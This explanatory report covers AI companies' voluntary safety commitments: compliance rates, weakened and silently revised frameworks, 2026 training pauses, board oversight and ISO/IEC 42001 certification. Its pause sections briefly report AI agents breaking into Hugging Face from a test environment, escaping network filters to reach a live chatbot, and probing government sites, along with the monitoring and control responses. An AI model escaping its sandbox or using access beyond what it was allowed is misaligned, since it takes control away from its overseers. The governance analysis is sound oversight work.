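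A more direct method is to test the product. In early 2024, Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* compared the two companies' public promises about election information with what they did, and reported discrepancies. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "a couple of bugs" had delayed the company's election prompt. A reader of Anthropic's policy documents would not have learned of the delay. Tests like this are rare, partly because they only work for promises about things users can see.

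Compliance with the Seoul commitments is also simple to check, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes twelve companies that have published one. Six have not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

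That makes 12 of the 20 signatories, or 10 of the original 16. The total grew because other companies joined later, and the UK government added their names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page only days before the deadline. METR's list dates from late 2025, but little seems to have changed since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found in July 2026 that Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and urged Mistral to publish one. A rate of 60% is not a good result for a promise that had a deadline, called for a public document and was made at a summit hosted by two governments.

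The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, used a stricter test, checking every component of the Seoul promise rather than only whether a document existed. Its press release, carried in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), reported just after the deadline that most of the original signatories had not met every component. Meta and xAI were among those that fell short, although both are on METR's list of companies that published a document.

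### What the frameworks promise, and for how long

A published framework may contain very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion might be whether the company defines the maximum risk it will accept. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it never mentions the subject and 100% if it covers it in exemplary detail, and tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

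Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. These low scores do not mean that companies broke promises, because none of them promised at Seoul to match the nuclear industry. A company that copied the best existing provision on each criterion from its competitors would score 54%. This undermines the excuse that better frameworks are impractical, since at least one developer has already committed to each of those provisions.

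Stelling and colleagues scored only the text, so a company could score well with an excellent framework that it ignored. They give xAI as an example of poor follow-through. Its framework contained a commitment to share test results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that normally reports them. An earlier draft of the framework also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The draft was not binding, but Grok 4 exceeded its thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final version, published in August, the month after the model's release, no longer contained any such thresholds.

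The Future of Life Institute's index covers what companies do as well as what they write. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, and could weigh the indicators as they liked. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades are a rather blunt measure of whether companies keep their promises, because the experts judged them against their own idea of good practice. One indicator, for example, is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, a political position that no company had promised to take. The institute also could not verify the companies' claims independently, and four of the nine did not answer its survey.

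Its most important finding for this question, which does not depend on the grades, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A promise to stop is only useful if it holds under competition, although a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting alternative in place, which also weakens the case for codes as a stopgap.

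*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), the newest study, tries to measure how often companies change their commitments without clearly disclosing it. It traced 710 individual commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks at seven companies. For 64% of the changes that mattered, someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would not learn both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. In about half of those cases, the company had mentioned the general kind of commitment, and counting them as disclosed lowers the figure to 30%. These figures exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions.

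Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This figure excludes 173 commitments that companies added. With those included, just under half of all changes fell into these categories. On the strict count, companies did not announce 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. For instance, one of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerned AI that speeds up AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. The next version referred only to "historical rates", while the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

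Zhu used language models to help with the first round of coding and relied on them entirely for the reliability checks, so no second person has coded the changes independently. All the models were versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies studied. When other Claude models recoded a sample of the changes, they often disagreed about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, though the overall shares moved by only a few percentage points. The 64% figure is therefore less precise than the paper's decimal places suggest, but the direction of the changes is better supported.

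Revisions of this kind are a serious problem for anyone measuring compliance. A researcher who compares a company's conduct with its current framework will find no breach if the company has already deleted the relevant promise. The Brennan Center and Wang and colleagues had fixed texts to check against, because no single company could rewrite the election accord or the White House commitments.

### Which promises companies keep

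Companies mostly keep promises that take little effort, are easy to see and are close to what they were doing anyway. All 16 White House signatories describe what their models can do, which they would do anyway to sell them. All 16 got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but membership did not require them to reveal anything in particular about risks. The commitment to mark AI-generated media got the highest scores, and six of the eight companies with audio or image models already sat on the steering committee of the main standards group for such marking.

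The timing of the signatures suggests the same thing. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 45%. The two-month difference is unlikely to explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, high scores partly reflect the kind of companies that signed rather than the effect of signing.

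Companies tend to do badly on promises that give somebody the power to interfere with them. Sharing information with government lets officials see problems early, and a trust and safety team with real authority can delay a launch. Paying outsiders to find flaws (34% on average) gives the company a list of flaws it has to deal with, and a company that pledges to pause can lose its lead. Cost alone doesn't explain the pattern, because no company got the point for helping citizens understand AI, which is cheap and visible. That zero may also be due to a strict criterion.

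The research method explains part of this pattern. Researchers who accept only public evidence would find that companies keep visible promises more often, even if companies kept all their promises equally well. This objection is strong for the security of model weights, where secrecy has a purpose, but weak for missing frameworks, unanswered letters and abandoned pause pledges, where the public record is itself what companies had promised or changed.

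### What a fair comparison with law would need

The 52% average can't be compared with compliance under a binding AI law, because nobody has measured that in the same way. Companies break laws too, and compliance with New York City's law on auditing hiring tools, for example, has also been weak. There is little evidence on the EU AI Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined how people who publish models on Hugging Face refer to the Act, about a month after some of its transparency duties took effect. Of the 1,394 description pages that mentioned it, 1,128 contained mostly short statements about who was responsible for compliance, not how anyone achieved it. Publishers can also comply without mentioning the Act, so silence doesn't establish non-compliance, a limitation the White House scores share.

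A fair comparison would start with one duty that is equally strict as a voluntary promise and as a law, such as publishing test results with each new model. The evidence would also have to be equally good for both. An inspector who can demand internal records will find breaches that a researcher reading company websites cannot, so a law could look less effective simply because more breaches of it are found.

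The comparison would also have to include companies that never sign. Suppose a country has ten developers. Five would sign a code and four of them would keep it, while a law with the same content would bind all ten and seven would obey. The code has the higher compliance rate, 80% against 70%, but the law gets three more developers to do what the public needs. This matters for the Seoul commitments because Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed them nor published a framework, so a count of signatories leaves both out.

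It is hardest to establish what companies would have done without the promise. This requires comparing signatories' behavior before and after signing, and comparing them with similar companies that did not sign, as researchers have done for the chemical industry. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once, so they could make neither comparison.

Zhu compares revisions to companies' frameworks before and after January 2026, when California's act on frontier AI began requiring large developers to publish and justify material changes. The share of unannounced changes was 60% in the three revisions before that date and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law failed, and the law never required companies to list each change. Still, a legal duty to explain does not seem to have made companies much more forthcoming. The frameworks are also harder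 to treat as purely voluntary from 2026 onwards, because a company that improves its text may be responding to California or the EU.

The White House Accord allows a better test. Before the 31 December deadlines that Stan lists, someone could record which of the six signatories already have a safety team and an external auditor, and do the same for Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign. They could then check all eight companies again in February. Eight companies are too few to settle much, but the comparison would help separate what the accord changed from what large developers would have done anyway.

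## How voluntary promises enter company management and boards

A company that signs a code still has to assign people to carry it out. Most frontier developers, for example, have promised in some form to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and several publish their internal rules for doing so. The promise has little practical effect until one employee is responsible for running the tests and another has the power to hold up a release.

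### One promise on its way through a company

The company first turns the promise into a written policy that defines dangerous capabilities, which models the tests cover and how often staff repeat them. For a frontier developer, this policy is the frontier safety framework. Its dated versions leave an easy record, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of changes. The usual weakness is the policy's scope. A rule about release would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because they did so from a test environment. Anthropic's policy does cover some models that only its staff use, including any that carry out large-scale, fully autonomous research. But the company gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that such a model is significantly riskier than earlier ones.

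The company must then make someone responsible for the policy. At Anthropic this is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions on developing and releasing models, checks major contracts against the policy and receives staff reports of breaches. Signed approvals show afterwards who approved a model. The weakness is that the same officer also interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it.

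A threshold is the result at which the company must act. One of Anthropic's is a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The record consists of test results and the staff's interpretation of them, and the results are often ambiguous. Anthropic (2026) reported, in explaining its latest rewrite of the policy, that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But a pass doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before such studies finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. A company under more commercial pressure could treat the same results as permission to release, unless its policy already specified what to do when tests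 are inconclusive.

Tests can also understate what a model can do. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some evaluations may have done so because they lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. The company responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. Outsiders would probably not have learned of these lapses if Anthropic had not published them.

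Someone has to be able to refuse a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's top leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. If the group asked for four more weeks of testing, the leadership could refuse, even after announcing a launch date. The written recommendation and refusal would then be the most valuable records in the process, but outsiders would be unlikely to see either.

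Anthropic's staff also describe the risks in a report every three to six months. Managers tend to soften bad news as they pass it up, and Anthropic has two sensible defences against this. The decision-makers and the board receive colleagues' criticisms along with the report, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted text. An employee who knows that a test went badly can therefore notice if the report leaves it out.

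The board is the last to be involved, usually after the decision has been made. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and any plans to release a model, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The board and the trust have to approve a report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the risk. Board minutes record what the directors knew and when. But if customers are already using the model by the time the directors read the report, the directors would have to order its withdrawal, which is harder than withholding approval.

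### The three lines, and what a board can add

The three-lines model is a standard way for banks and other large companies to divide up risk management. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies it to AI developers. The first line is the people who build and run the models, who are responsible for the risks of their own work. The second line is specialists in risk, safety and compliance, who advise the first line and challenge its results. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two lines work and reports to the board rather than to senior managers.

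To keep the promise to test before release, engineers would run the biology tests, and a risk team would check that they had tested the same version that customers will get. Internal auditors might then check whether the tests came before the launch in each of the last ten releases. The auditors need to be independent because engineers have deadlines, and the risk team usually answers to the same chief executive who wants the launch. The White House Accord's internal checking team could belong to the second line, with the risk team, or the third, with the internal auditors, depending on who can dismiss its members.

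Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues that internal audit could find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett also concedes that it adds friction, can be captured by senior managers and depends on auditors who can recognise a bad practice. The last point is serious for AI, because few auditors could tell whether a test for biological weapons skills was any good. Banks also had internal audit before the 2008 financial crisis, and it didn't prevent the crisis. Still, many developers seem to lack an independent internal audit function, judging by the zeros Stelling and colleagues gave their frameworks in this area. Anthropic's policy provides for regular internal reviews and roughly annual third-party reviews, though the third party checks whether the company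 followed its procedures, not whether the resulting risks were acceptable.

Unlike a safety manager, a board committee can question internal auditors without executives present, hire its own experts, and ask the full board to replace the chief executive or cut their pay. A manager who wants to delay a launch has to persuade a superior, whereas the board has authority over the executives. But directors are mostly part-time, and without internal audit (the third line) they know only what the executives tell them.

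### Companies that only use AI

Most companies buy AI tools rather than train models, and their promises are closer to "we use AI responsibly in hiring". To keep such a promise, a supermarket chain that rents the CV-ranking tool described earlier would start with an inventory of its AI systems, listing the purpose, supplier and responsible manager of each. Inventories go out of date quickly because companies often start using AI without buying it. An update may add a ranking button to the personnel software, or a recruiter may paste CVs into a chatbot. Entries can also be too vague. The accounting firm KPMG has made Claude available to more than 276,000 staff, according to Anthropic, and an entry that read only "Claude" would not show whether they use it to tidy up emails or to judge a client's accounts.

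The chain would then write an impact assessment, which sets out whom the tool could harm and how the company would notice. A personnel manager could use it to ask why the tool treats lateness as the sign of a bad employee. The assessment is of little use if the chain has already signed a three-year contract, or if the manager copies the answers from the vendor's brochure. Supplier rules cover what the chain cannot see for itself, for instance by requiring the vendor to give warning before it changes the underlying model. They can fail when the vendor rents that model from a frontier developer and learns of changes late. ISO/IEC 42001 gives companies a common structure for these measures, but small firms rarely have internal auditors, so the manager who chose the tool often checks it too.

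Ordinary companies can stop using an AI tool more easily than frontier developers can hold back a model, because the model is the developer's main product. The supermarket can switch the tool off and go back to reading CVs at a modest cost.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their rules

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Most of the changes were small, but small changes can matter. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, the company amended a footnote so that the standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders.

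Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from February 2026, changed the policy's central promise. The earlier policy required specific safeguards for any model that reached a given capability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the earlier policy also included a commitment to pause development. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not commit to following those recommendations on its own.

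Anthropic gave three main reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, so governments had not stepped in as the company had hoped. And the safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, it cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that fully protecting model weights from the most capable states is "currently not possible". The company could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to pass, but decided this would defeat the purpose. The policy adds that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

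According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders nevertheless thought that Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments could be trusted. The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, conceding that it was easy to see the old policy as "binding ourselves to the mast" and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, but arguing that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. Calling this an impression is hard to reconcile with Williams and Freund, who treat the pause as an actual commitment.

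The argument against pausing alone is serious, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The company has kept a narrower version. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model, it will delay as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. This may rarely apply, because Anthropic itself says the leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. The new risk reports give the public much more information than before, and a later revision let the trust demand an external review of them. But these additions mostly require Anthropic to explain its decisions rather than pause development.

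OpenAI announced its own rewrite in August 2026. Most of its framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The framework has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that it needed a broader approach because risks now arise throughout training. It also disclosed there that Astra, one of its upcoming models, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. That was an awkward time to revise the rules for that level, although OpenAI was tightening its safeguards in practice.

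Both companies also keep separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the EU AI Act and California's frontier AI law. A company can therefore change its voluntary policy without necessarily changing what it has told regulators.

### The pauses of 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use internet-connected tools, then allowed the runs to resume case by case. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it planned to release. In August, its largest planned run was still on hold.

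OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Under the new system, if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This rule sets out in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear, which thresholds for releasing models often fail to do. The monitoring uses a considerable amount of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored activity uses.

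A second pause followed in September. On the 20th, an agent in training that was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI already had a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable) for this training. The company said the case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It stopped the run, and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Because the assumption had been written down, the company knew which argument had failed when the assumption proved false.

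When OpenAI paused training of its latest models, the company itself wrote the case for resuming, judged it and decided when to restart. It said it would do so "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), and the pause ended on 1 October. By then, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it called full safety cases an aspiration. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added required reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. The review before staff use closes part of the gap left by rules that apply only at release.

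In August, Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause in training. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still announced a delay, in an essay that also called for legislation (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, which says Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

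Amodei presented the delay as a recent decision to demand a higher standard, not as a requirement of the written policy. The company deserves credit for acting without an accident forcing it to. But a delay that depends on leaders' judgement is only as reliable as those leaders, and outsiders cannot check what the original schedule was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate".

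### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Boards depend on employees who are willing to report problems. On 9 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

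Korbak says OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also warned that messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

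The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets to protect, but a company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule in a way that frightens people who have done nothing wrong. Three weeks earlier, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) had reported that the company was introducing a new internal process for raising safety issues. Staff will use it only if they think it is safe. A board committee could be useful in this dispute because it can read the investigation file and question both sides without relying on the managers who made the decision.

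Anthropic's policy offers staff more protection on paper. They can report breaches anonymously and choose between recipients. If the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one of those recipients is a director. The company also promises to protect staff from retaliation, but that promise is hard to judge until someone has made a damaging report.

### What can hold a board to its promise

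Anthropic's board can approve changes to the safety policy after consulting the trust, which has no veto. The trust's influence comes from its power to elect a majority of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they would not profit from an early launch. But the directors they choose can still vote to relax the policy.

Because of the trust's power, shareholders cannot replace most of the directors, whether to remove a costly safeguard or to keep one. They can sell their shares, but many investors would be more likely to sell over a delayed product than over a weakened policy.

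Employees are probably the stronger check for now, because leading researchers are hard to replace. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says other companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits name a practice mainly to fit in. One of Anthropic's own thresholds also describes models that could do the work of all its researchers, and a threat to resign would count for much less if such models existed.

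Insurers, by contrast, lose money from an accident and gain nothing from an early launch. They can make safeguards a condition of cover and refuse to pay if a company lied about them. This works well for ordinary losses that insurers can estimate from past cases, such as discrimination claims against the supermarket, but badly for catastrophes. There are no past cases of a model helping somebody build a biological weapon, and the damage could exceed what any insurer can pay.

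In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, directors also have a legal duty to make a good-faith effort to have serious risks reported to them, and not to ignore warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court let a shareholder's case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board appeared to have no system for monitoring food safety. An AI developer's board that never discussed dangerous capabilities could face a similar claim. But a board that reads regular reports and then votes to relax the policy has probably met this duty. Both companies are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. This gives directors some legal protection if they decide to pause, but doesn't require them to.

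Once a company is listed, disclosure rules can make it liable for misleading investors about its voluntary promises. If Anthropic tells investors that it tests every model before release but doesn't, shareholders who lose money may be able to sue. They could not sue merely because the company openly changed the policy. American courts also often dismiss claims based on vague statements such as "we take safety seriously". The rules therefore discourage false promises, but they also give a company's lawyers a reason to replace "every model before release" with vaguer wording.

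## How AI certification works and what a label tells a buyer

A company can pay an outside auditor to check the kind of management arrangements described in the previous section. The main standard for these audits is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. KPMG (2025), which certifies companies under the standard, describes an AI management system as a structured set of policies, processes and controls. How much a certificate for such a system tells a buyer about a particular product depends on what the auditor examined and how many bad products would have passed.

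### The steps to a certificate

The vendor of the CV-ranking tool would begin by writing a scope statement, which sets out the parts of the business and the AI systems that the certificate will cover. The vendor therefore largely decides what the auditor will see. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, has a certificate that covers four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. A customer who uses a different Amazon AI product learns nothing about it from that certificate. The CV vendor could put only its customer-service chatbot in scope and still truthfully tell the city that it held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Certifiers' rules forbid a client from implying that a certificate covers more than its scope, but a hurried buyer may still assume that it does.

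The vendor then prepares for the audit with a gap analysis, comparing its practices with the standard's requirements, often with a consultant's help. The standard's annex lists 38 controls, covering areas such as data quality and a system's effects on people, and the vendor has to justify leaving any of them out. If the vendor found that nobody had recorded why lateness is treated as a sign of a bad employee, it would carry out an impact assessment, appoint someone to review it, and run the new procedures for a few months, because the auditor will want to see records as well as policies. The vendor also has to complete an internal audit and a management review before the certifier can approve anything.

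The certifier's audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor mostly reads documents and decides whether the vendor is ready for the second. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and checks samples of their work to see whether they do what the documents describe. For example, if the vendor changed its tool forty times last year, the auditor might pick five changes and ask for the impact assessment behind each.

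If one of the five is missing, the auditor would probably record a minor non-conformity, meaning that the vendor has failed to meet a requirement but the failure doesn't put the whole system in doubt. A credible plan to fix it is normally enough for certification. If all five are missing, the non-conformity is major, and the vendor gets no certificate until it has corrected the problem and the certifier has checked the correction. People at the certifier who took no part in the audit then make the final decision.

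The certificate lasts three years. The certifier comes back at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system, and does a fuller audit before renewing the certificate. AWS announced its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

A clean audit means that the auditors found the requirements met in whatever they sampled. Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026) reported that auditors raised no non-conformities at Dynascale, a group that sells AI and workforce-management software. That does not mean they found the software fair to workers, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate and no minimum fairness score. If the CV vendor had questioned the lateness measure and wrongly cleared it, the auditor could still confirm that the right people had signed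 the form.

The certificate is more informative when the buyer is worried about management. *Clayton Utz secures ISO 42001 AI management certification in Australian first* (So, 2026) reports on a law firm that was certified for its use of AI. A client of that firm mainly wants to know whether lawyers check the software's output and keep confidential papers out of the software, which are questions about procedures.

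### The chain above the certifier

Accreditation bodies assess certifiers against published standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for firms that certify any kind of management system, such as those for the two audit stages and the yearly visits. ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for certifying AI management systems, because AI raises particular problems of ethics, data quality, risk and transparency that auditors need specialised knowledge to judge (ISO, 2025). Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 as their criteria when they assess a certifier (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025). These bodies are mostly national, such as DAkkS in Germany, and they recognise one another's work through an international arrangement now run by Global ACI, the successor to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF).

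ISO/IEC 42006, which sets the AI-specific rules for certifiers, appeared in July 2025, eight months after AWS announced its accredited certificate. A buyer with an older certificate should ask whether an accreditation body has since assessed the certifier against those rules. Firms without any accreditation can also sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

The city can look up a certificate in CertSearch, an online register that the IAF and its members created. *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications* (Johnston, 2025) reports that the register also alerts users when a certificate's status changes. A vendor's absence from the register proves little, because DAkkS, the German accreditation body, does not require the certifiers it accredits to upload anything and says that storing certificate data outside the EU may even be unlawful (*No obligation to use the IAF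 CertSearch database*). The safer course is to ask the vendor for the certificate itself and check the scope, the expiry date and the name of the accreditation body.

Anyone who thinks a certified company is breaking the standard has to complain to the certifier, which the company pays. If that fails, ISO offers to help the two sides talk, but it cannot guarantee a resolution and accepts no liability. The rejected job applicant could use this route if she knew the certificate existed, though the most she could achieve is that the vendor loses it.

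ISO/IEC 42001 certificates still seem fairly rare. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), the first to include the AI standard, counts more than 3.28 million accredited certificates valid at the end of 2025 across all the standards it covers. The three largest standards, on quality, the environment and workplace safety, account for about 2.95 million. The remaining certificates, roughly 330,000, are split between ISO/IEC 42001 and all the other standards, including information security, which had 96,709 certificates in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). Press coverage from the summer of 2026 also suggests small numbers, since it still reported Clayton Utz's certificate as an Australian first and Dynascale's as probably the first on the Isle of Man. By comparison, 20% of enterprises in the European Union used AI in 2025, according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from Estonia's standards body,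 EVS.

### Schemes that examine the product

Several other schemes examine the AI system itself, which is closer to what the city needs.

Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022 as a testing framework with its own software. A company runs technical tests on its model for properties such as fairness and robustness, answers questions about its procedures, and receives a report. The CV vendor could use it to compare how often the tool wrongly rejects good applicants from different ethnic groups. This would be a much more direct check than anything in ISO/IEC 42001, but it depends on the test data. If those data also define a good employee as a punctual one, the test standard will contain the same mistake as the tool, and the tool will look fair. AI Verify has no pass mark and grants no certificate. The vendor can also run the tests alone, in which case the result is a first-party audit.

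IEEE CertifAIEd, from the engineers' association IEEE, does lead to a certificate. Assessors examine a particular system against criteria for transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias. A capable assessor would have good reason to ask the vendor about lateness, because the bias criteria cover how this tool treats people as well as whether the vendor has a procedure for considering it.

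AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also arranges insurance for agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from AIUC and the American accountants' institute AICPA that combines AIUC-1 certification with SOC 2, an established audit of how service companies protect their customers' data. Testers test the agents directly and repeat the tests every quarter. If a vendor replaces the model inside its recruiting agent in February, a quarterly tester would find the change by May. A yearly audit might not happen until November, by which time the agent could have dealt with thousands of applicants. Quarterly tests can still miss anything the test set leaves out, and a vendor that knows the tests can prepare for them.

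Desai, whose firm sells AI assessments, also warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement. Product testing does not remove this problem. A tester might spend a month trying to trick the recruiting agent into leaking personal data, then issue an accurate report that does not cover which applicants the agent rejects.

Switzerland's Digital Trust Label is meant for the public. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a foundation, developed it for digital services in general, and auditors check a service's security, data protection, reliability and fairness towards users. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compared ten AI governance instruments and rated only this label as sending a strong signal to the market. A label this broad is easy to recognise but can cover less detail about any one use. India's fairness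 standard, which includes a certification process (Agarwal and Nene), is narrower and leaves more room for that detail. It would help the city more than the Swiss label, but few members of the public would recognise it.

### The arithmetic of a label

A label should raise a buyer's confidence only if good products are more likely to carry it than bad ones. Written as probabilities, the condition is:

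P(label | good) > P(label | bad)

The vertical bar means "given that the product is". Both sides depend on which applicants pass the audit and also on which makers apply, a factor that is easy to overlook.

In a hypothetical market of 1,000 hiring tools, 600 are good and 400 are bad. Makers of good tools often have a reputation and see less need for a certificate, so only 40% apply. Makers of bad tools have more to gain from one, and 70% apply. The certifier receives 240 good tools and 280 bad ones. It passes 95% of the good tools, or 228.

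If the certifier is fairly strict and passes 30% of the bad applicants, 84 bad tools also get the label. The probability that a labelled tool is good is then 228 / (228 + 84), or 73%, a useful improvement on the 60% from choosing at random. If the certifier passes 70% of the bad applicants, 196 bad tools get the label, and the probability falls to 228 / (228 + 196), or 54%. The buyer would then do better to choose at random, and better still to choose a tool without the label.

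| Bad applicants that pass | Labelled tools that are good | Unlabelled tools that are good | Labelled tools that are good if every maker applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73% | 54% | 83% |
| 70% | 54% | 65% | 67% |
| 95% | 46% | 74% | 60% |

The label stops helping buyers identify good tools when the pass rate for bad applicants reaches about 54%, because 38% of the good tools and 38% of the bad ones then carry it.

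The last column bears on whether voluntary certification can replace law. If every maker had to apply, even the lax certifier in the second row would raise the buyer's confidence from 60% to 67%. When applying is voluntary, the same audits mislead buyers because untrustworthy makers are more likely to apply. A law requiring all makers to apply would remove this problem, even if the audits were no stricter.

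In the bottom row, the certifier passes good and bad applicants equally often. Even a careful auditor could produce this result if the records have nothing to do with whether the tool is good. A management-system audit would come close to it if makers of bad tools kept their records as tidy as makers of good ones. Careful management and good products probably go together to some extent, but the ISO survey counts valid certificates, so a buyer cannot use it to estimate how many bad applicants pass.

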